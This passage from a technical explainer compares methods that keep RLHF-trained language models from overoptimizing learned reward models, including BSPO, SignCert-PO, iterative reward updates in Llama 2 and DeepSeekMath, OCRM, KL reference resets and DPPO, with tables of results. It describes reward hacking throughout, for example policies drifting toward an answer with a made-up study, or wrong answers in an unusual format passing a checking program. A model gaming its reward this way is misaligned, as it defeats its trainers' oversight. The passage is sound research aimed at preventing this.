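BSPO has some protection against this. ScoreLM's next-token probabilities must sum to one, so it can't assign high probability to every continuation, and BSPO never gives a bonus for a supported token. ScoreLM also starts with knowledge of language from pretraining, whereas Tien and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on continuous measurements of position and movement. But BSPO relies on a frozen network to score the output of a policy that keeps changing during training, so longer or stronger optimization could still find bad text that ScoreLM counts as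 supported.

Fresh feedback did not solve the robots' problem either. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten movements from the current policy, labelled comparisons that included them, and updated the reward network and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward network's test error was very low, but the policies still performed poorly.

### An independent comparison

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested BSPO against a method of their own, SignCert-PO. Their ordinary training method was Dr.GRPO, which has no critic and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. A gold reward model, or GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger models, compared the results with human-written or other reference responses:

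| Task and policy | Starting model | Dr.GRPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
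| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

BSPO clearly improved on Dr.GRPO in the first two rows, where each figure is an average of three runs. It did worse with the two larger summarization models, and on AlpacaFarm the policy ended below its starting point. Those four BSPO results come from single runs. The researchers were also testing a rival to BSPO, although they tuned every method by its win rate under the judge.

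These results don't replicate Dai and colleagues' experiment, because the starting policy generated the feedback responses. With μ equal to π_ref, the KL penalty omits nothing, and BSPO loses its main theoretical advantage. Still, the comparison shows that a support constraint doesn't reliably prevent overoptimization in the matched case. BSPO also took 25% to 32% longer per training step than Dr.GRPO. Dai and colleagues called its overhead negligible, but they compared it with PPO, which already trains a critic.

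SignCert-PO looks for unreliable scores without using the feedback data at all. The last layer of a reward model computes the score as w·h + b, where h is a list of features that the network has extracted from the response. Let A be a response's score minus the group average, and h̄ the group's average features. Then A = w·(h − h̄), and the smallest change to w that can reverse its sign has length

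Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues multiply each response's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses both score 0.2 above average, and their features are at distances of 1 and 4 from the average, so their values of Δ are 0.2 and 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the multipliers are 0.5 and −1, which halve the first response's effect and reverse the second's.

With Pythia 1B, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% under Dr.GRPO but stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold score collapsed under both methods.

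## Moving the feedback, the reference or both: Llama 2, DeepSeekMath and off-policy corrected reward modeling

BSPO and SignCert-PO leave the reward model fixed while the policy changes. A team can instead update the reward model during training, either by labelling the policy's newest responses or by reweighting old comparisons. It can also move the reference, so the KL penalty measures distance from a later policy. OpenAI's 2019 online experiments retrained the reward model on fresh samples but kept the original reference.

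### Llama 2: new comparisons before each round

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two variants of the model. Meta collected these choices in weekly batches and used them to train better reward models, which it then used to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new round, annotators compared responses from the latest versions, because "reward model accuracy can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in all, about 22 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues did.

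Each reward model learned from comparisons of the latest model's responses, from earlier batches and from public datasets. Meta had used the public datasets to get started and kept them because they did no visible harm. If the latest version wrote a tenth of the labelled responses, its probability for any response would be at most 10 times the probability under μ. With that version as the reference, the term the KL penalty omits would be at most log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

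Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing, so the test data changed with the training data. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of the helpfulness test comparisons. It agreed on 80.7% of pairs where annotators called one response significantly better, and on 54.7% where they saw hardly any difference. The same model reached 80.0% on a public set of Stanford comparisons, so testing it only on responses from other sources would have made it look considerably better. But the 63.2% figure combines batches from all the rounds, so it doesn't show how accurate the reward model was on the newest responses.

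### Which model was the reference for Llama 2

Up to RLHF-V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, which has no KL penalty and therefore no KL reference. Meta sampled K answers to each prompt from the most recent 70B model, selected the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on the selected answers. It also fine-tuned the smaller models on these answers.

After V4, Meta ran PPO from the rejection-sampling checkpoint, with a penalty for moving away from what Touvron and colleagues call the "original policy". This is most likely that checkpoint, but the wording leaves some doubt because the same passage describes the policy to be optimised as the pretrained language model.

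Rejection sampling limits how far a single round can go. The paper's plots cover up to 100 samples per prompt, and choosing the best of 100 gives a divergence of at most 3.6 nats from the model that generated them. Several rounds go much further. If fine-tuning reproduced the chosen answers exactly and the reward model never changed, four rounds of best-of-100 would be equivalent to choosing the best of 100 million answers from the first model, a divergence of 17.4 nats. If the first model had generated all 2.8 million of Meta's labelled responses, they would probably include none that good. With new comparisons in each round, the reward model only has to rank answers within a few nats of those annotators have just compared.

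In the PPO stage, β was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. Meta first whitened the reward, which normally rescales it to a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.005, a gain of one standard deviation would offset the penalty on 200 nats of divergence, close to the 250 nats at which OpenAI's summarization policy wrote rows of question marks. The penalty alone was therefore too weak to keep the policy near its reference. Meta also limited PPO to between 200 and 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop early.

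Touvron and colleagues checked for overoptimization with a second, more general reward model trained on public data. They saw no divergence between its scores and those of their own reward models, and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. In human evaluations, the 70B model beat ChatGPT on 36% of prompts and tied on 31.5%. This shows that the whole procedure produced a good model, but Meta reports no run with an out-of-date reward model, so we can't tell how much the fresh comparisons helped.

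Always training on the latest model's answers also had a drawback. RLHF-V3, trained only on samples from V2, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem.

### DeepSeekMath: both distributions follow the policy

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) goes a step further and moves the reference as well. The paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its iterative version repeats these steps:

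- Set the reference to the current policy.
- Train the policy with the reward model and a KL penalty towards that reference.
- Collect new training data for the reward model from the policy's samples, and continue training the reward model on them with 10% of historical data mixed in.

The next round starts by resetting the reference to the policy whose samples the reward model was just trained on. If 10% means a tenth of the new training set, the reference generated at least 90% of that set, and the omitted term is at most log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. This is the closest match between μ and π_ref in any procedure here that updates its reward model. In general, the match depends on sampling the new data at the end of a round, since samples from the middle would come from earlier policies.

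DeepSeek could do this because a program produced the labels by checking whether the final answer was correct. Human annotators would have to label new answers as the policy changed, as they did for Llama 2. The main training run used a KL coefficient of 0.04 and 64 answers per question. In a two-round experiment with the 7B model, accuracy on two maths benchmarks rose substantially, mostly in the first round. Both the reward model and the reference changed between rounds, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

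Another comparison in the paper suggests that fresh samples help even when the reward is already accurate. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.3B model on answers that a rule had marked correct, sampled either from the starting model or from the model in training. The two runs did about equally well at first, but fresh samples from the model in training gave better results later. Some of the benefit of repeated rounds may therefore not come from keeping a reward model accurate.

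### Why a reward model can be right for one policy and wrong for the next

Collecting new human labels is slow and expensive. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) instead propose refitting the reward model to the original comparisons with new weights. They assume the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches human preferences exactly. The best fit is then a compromise, and the right compromise depends on which responses matter.

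For example, suppose quality depends only on length and equals 4x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words. Quality is then highest at 200 words. Suppose also that the reward model can learn only a straight line. If the starting policy's responses are spread evenly around 100 words, the line with the least squared error has a slope of +2, so the reward model scores longer responses higher. For a later policy that writes around 300 words, the best line has a slope of −2. Training on millions more comparisons of short responses would still give a slope of +2.

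Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons from the starting policy. Their argument assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot match the true reward on every response. Otherwise, unlimited data from any policy that can write the same responses would lead to the same fit. They show the effect in a small artificial problem, where the reward model is a network with only four hidden units and the true reward has many peaks. Ordinary PPO improved and then stagnated, while three rounds with reweighted data came close to the best policy. The problem may be milder for a billion-parameter reward model, which is far more flexible.

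### The weighted loss and its guarantee

Let π₁ be the starting policy, which wrote all the labelled responses, and π_i a later policy. The method, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), multiplies each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by

w = [π_i(y_w|x) π_i(y_l|x)] / [π₁(y_w|x) π₁(y_l|x)]

This is importance weighting, the change of measure used earlier to convert an average error under μ into one under π. The average weighted loss on the old pairs equals the average loss on new pairs sampled from π_i. The distribution of prompts and the labellers' choice probabilities cancel because they are the same for both policies. The method needs π₁'s probability for every labelled response, so it suits feedback on a known model's responses better than comparisons from public sources. WPO doesn't need this probability because it leaves out the denominator.

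Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the refitted reward model's loss on pairs from π_i exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

4W R_N + W C √(2 log(2/δ)/N)

Here N is the number of pairs, W is the largest possible weight, and C is the largest possible loss on one pair. R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well reward models of this kind can fit random labels. It shrinks as N grows, so with enough data the refitted model approaches the best fit for π_i. Without the weights, part of the excess loss can remain no matter how much data comes from π₁.

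For realistic weights, though, the bound is too large to be useful. The language-model experiments used 278,496 pairs. With δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.0051 × W × C, which exceeds C, the largest possible loss, once W exceeds 194. This happens if a policy makes both responses in even one possible pair 14 times more likely.

Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. In the example with responses A, B and C, the policy at 0.44 nats had a coverage coefficient of 2.16 with respect to the reference. If the reference had generated all the pairs, the usual measure of effective sample size would divide the number of pairs by 2.16⁴, or about 22, so the 278,496 weighted pairs would be equivalent to about 12,800 unweighted ones. Weighting cannot make up for kinds of response that are missing from the data.

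The theorem is about the reward model's loss, and Ackermann and colleagues say that their method need not lead to the best policy.

### Results on summaries and chat

In theory, the reward model should be refitted after every policy update. That would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues refit it after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also move the KL reference to the current policy. They reason that the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and that the refitted reward model is accurate near the current policy.

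An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training pairs, and also judged the final policies against reference responses:

| Task and policy | Starting model | DPO | PPO | Two rounds of OCRM | Three rounds of OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
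| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three rounds of OCRM, so the gain is clear. The other rows are single runs. The gains on summaries are large and consistent, but those on AlpacaFarm are small enough to be due to chance. The 6.9B experiment used GRPO instead of PPO. When GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, PPO won 57.0% of comparisons and three rounds of OCRM won 70.4%.

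OCRM took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO, mostly because each refit took 52 minutes. In a single series of runs, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three rounds to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. Refitting more often than every 100,000 samples made the results worse, contrary to what the theory suggests. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because they reset PPO's critic at each refit, and a new critic is inaccurate at first.

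They also tested a method that compares the current policy's own responses but generates the labels itself, so the comparisons are only as useful as those labels. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt, a second model groups those with the same meaning, and the method labels responses from the largest group as better than responses from the others. With Pythia 1B on summaries, this won 57.1% of comparisons, below ordinary PPO's 62.9%, though its runs varied widely.

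### Most of the two-round gain came with the new reference

OCRM changes the reward model, the reference and the critic together. To separate their effects, Ackermann and colleagues ran each version once with Pythia 1B on summaries:

| Version | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with the critic and optimiser reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the reference moved and the old reward model kept | 67.5% | −7.71 |
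| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained by two rounds of OCRM. PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds, so the remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. Even the 7.9 points are uncertain, since they come from one run of each kind.

This result is evidence that leaving the feedback region does not always do harm. The starting policy had written all the responses in the feedback data, so μ and the original reference were the same. Moving the reference let the policy go further from both, and the gold score rose even though the reward model had not been retrained. The reward model must have generalised well enough to guide the policy further than the original penalty had let it go.

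The formula for the optimal policy explains what moving the reference does. With the same reward r and the same β, one round of training to the optimum gives π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β). A second round with π₂ as the reference gives

π₃ ∝ π₂ exp(r/β) ∝ π₁ exp(2r/β)

A single round with β halved would produce the same policy, and m rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by m. Although the experiment moved the reference, in this idealised setting that only weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

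Ackermann and colleagues recognise that moving the reference weakens the penalty, and they tested whether a smaller β would work as well. PPO improved when they lowered β from 0.05 to 0.03, but no value they tried matched OCRM, even at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Halving β gives PPO the same optimum as moving the reference once, so any difference between the two must come from incomplete training, the other resets or chance. In their main comparisons for Pythia 1B, they kept β at 0.05, which was not PPO's best setting, though they didn't tune β for OCRM either.

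A weaker penalty helps only if the reward model is still reliable where the policy goes. In the three-response example it isn't: one round of training at β = 0.1 raised C, the answer with the made-up study, to 20% of responses and lowered true quality to 0.51. A team could then do any of the following in a second round, assuming that fresh feedback makes the scores correct:

| Second round | Share of C | True quality |
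|---|---|---|
| Move the reference, keep the old reward model | 86% | 0.09 |
| Keep the reference, retrain on the policy's responses | 0.002% | 0.63 |
| Move the reference and retrain on the policy's responses | 0.04% | 0.63 |

Fresh feedback solves the problem here whether or not the reference moves, because C now makes up a fifth of the policy's responses and labellers are sure to see it. If the reference moves and the reward model doesn't, C comes to dominate the policy's responses. Trainers would then see KL divergences of 0.44 nats in the first round and 1.00 in the second, but the final policy is 3.55 nats from the original reference, far more than the sum of the two.

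### Weights that stay close to 1

OCRM differs only slightly from the run with only the reference moved, so it is unclear how much the weights themselves contribute. Raw importance weights would vary enormously, since a pair in which each response has become e^10 times as likely has a weight of e^20, or about 485 million. Ackermann and colleagues reduce this variation by replacing each weight w with w/(0.9 + 0.1w), which can't exceed 10, and then raising the result to the power η = 0.001.

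With that exponent, the largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or 1.002. A pair that has become e^100 times less likely still has a weight of 0.90. A pair's probability would have to fall by a factor of about e^693 to halve its weight. Refitting the reward model therefore uses almost the same data with almost the same weights.

Ackermann and colleagues defend the correction with their ablations. Neither resetting the critic nor moving the reference matched the full method. They also varied η on a related Pythia 1B model, with two rounds of training and without the 0.9 and 0.1 adjustment:

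| η | Weight of a pair that is e^100 times less likely | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 0.74 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 72.2% |
| PPO | – | 64.4% |

Every setting beat PPO, but they all also moved the reference, which PPO kept fixed. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.01 left the win rate unchanged. If the weights were responsible for most of the gain, a tenfold change in η should have had some effect.

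They also suggest that, because their chat responses have 106 tokens, η = 0.001 roughly replaces the ratio for a whole response with the geometric mean of its token ratios. The geometric mean corresponds to an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.0094, which is about nine times larger than 0.001 and much closer to 0.01.

The three-round result is better evidence for refitting, at 4.2 points above the run that only moved the reference. But the ablation table doesn't give the number of rounds in that run, so the two may differ in more than refitting. Refitting could also help without any weights, because a second reward model trained on the same pairs may make different chance errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with models that differed only in their random seeds. A policy that has learned to exploit the first model's errors would then lose some of that advantage. Measuring what the weights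 add would require a run that refits the reward model with η = 0, so that all pairs count equally, and moves the reference in the same way. Ackermann and colleagues don't report such a run.

OCRM does improve on PPO in these tests, but they don't show that importance weighting is the reason.

### Reference resets when a program checks the answer

Moving only the reference is now a technique for training on problems whose answers a program can check. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), which periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser. It does this because training against a fixed reference tends to stall after a few hundred steps, as the accumulated KL divergence comes to outweigh the reward in the objective. Ackermann and colleagues call these resets identical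 to their own run with a moved reference and an old reward model.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same resets and keeps a KL penalty because it slowed the loss of variety in the model's responses more reliably than the other measures the researchers tried, and because it stabilised training. Neither benefit requires the reference to be near any feedback data.

After each reset, KL(π‖π_ref) returns to zero, however far the policy has moved from the original model. In DeepSeekMath's procedure, the reward model has just been trained on the new reference's responses, so a small divergence from that reference still implies that the policy is close to the reward model's recent training data. A ProRL reset does not include this training step. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets, and by the formula above, repeated resets with an unchanged reward steadily weaken the constraint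 keeping the policy near the original model.

This matters much less if a program checks the answers, but the program may still be wrong on responses unlike those its developers tested. For example, they may have tested it on the answer formats of earlier models, and a later policy could write wrong answers in a different format that the program marks as correct. A small divergence from a recently reset reference does not prevent this, because the reference may already use that format.

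### Dropping the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, removes the reference altogether. It leaves out the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. It also uses no learned reward model, to avoid reward hacking, and instead gives +1 for a final answer equivalent to the correct one and −1 for any other. Dropping the KL penalty fits with having no learned reward model, so DAPO would be a poor guide for a team that kept a learned reward model and dropped only the penalty.

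Removing the penalty can still damage abilities that the program doesn't check. *APO* (2025), which studied models that reason about images as well as text, compared training with and without the penalty. The model without it learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks at most steps, but apparently began to decline later while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model was consistently better on general benchmarks. The study's method varies the strength of the penalty with the difficulty of each question, so that the model can move further where needed.

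### Staying close to the sampling distribution

By 2026, some teams that had dropped the reference were using a different kind of regularisation, which Lambert describes in his lecture as aimed at drift from the sampling distribution, meaning the policy that wrote the responses in the current batch. That policy can differ from the one being updated because the two may run on different software and long tasks can finish several updates after they began. In TMax, the recipe for terminal agents, training became unstable in tasks with more than ten turns but not in tasks with fewer than five. Lambert now considers drift from the sampler, rather than from the starting model, the main cause of failure in such training.

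PPO already limits this drift by clipping the ratio π(token)/π_samp(token), where π_samp is the sampling policy. With a typical limit of 20%, PPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.00012, but still allows another token's probability to fall from 0.90 to 0.75. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that this restrains common tokens too little and rare tokens, which are often useful for exploration, too much.

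*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which estimates the divergence between the two policies directly. In its simplest form, DPPO measures the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Once that change exceeds a threshold δ, it discards any update that would increase the change further. With δ at 0.1, the rise from 0.0001 to 0.00012 is negligible, but the fall from 0.90 to 0.75 is too large. Qi and colleagues report more efficient and stable training than with GRPO.

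Neither limit restricts how far a policy can move in total, because the sampling policy is replaced with each new batch. Suppose a single token decides whether a response is of kind C, and the reward model overrates C. If the limits held exactly, PPO's clip would let C's share of responses grow by a factor of 1.2 per batch, so a rise from 1% to 20% would take 17 batches. DPPO with δ at 0.1 would allow the same rise in two. In both cases, the policy would stay close to its sampler at every step. A team that uses DPPO with a learned reward model therefore needs another way to notice when the policy produces responses unlike those on which the reward model was tested.
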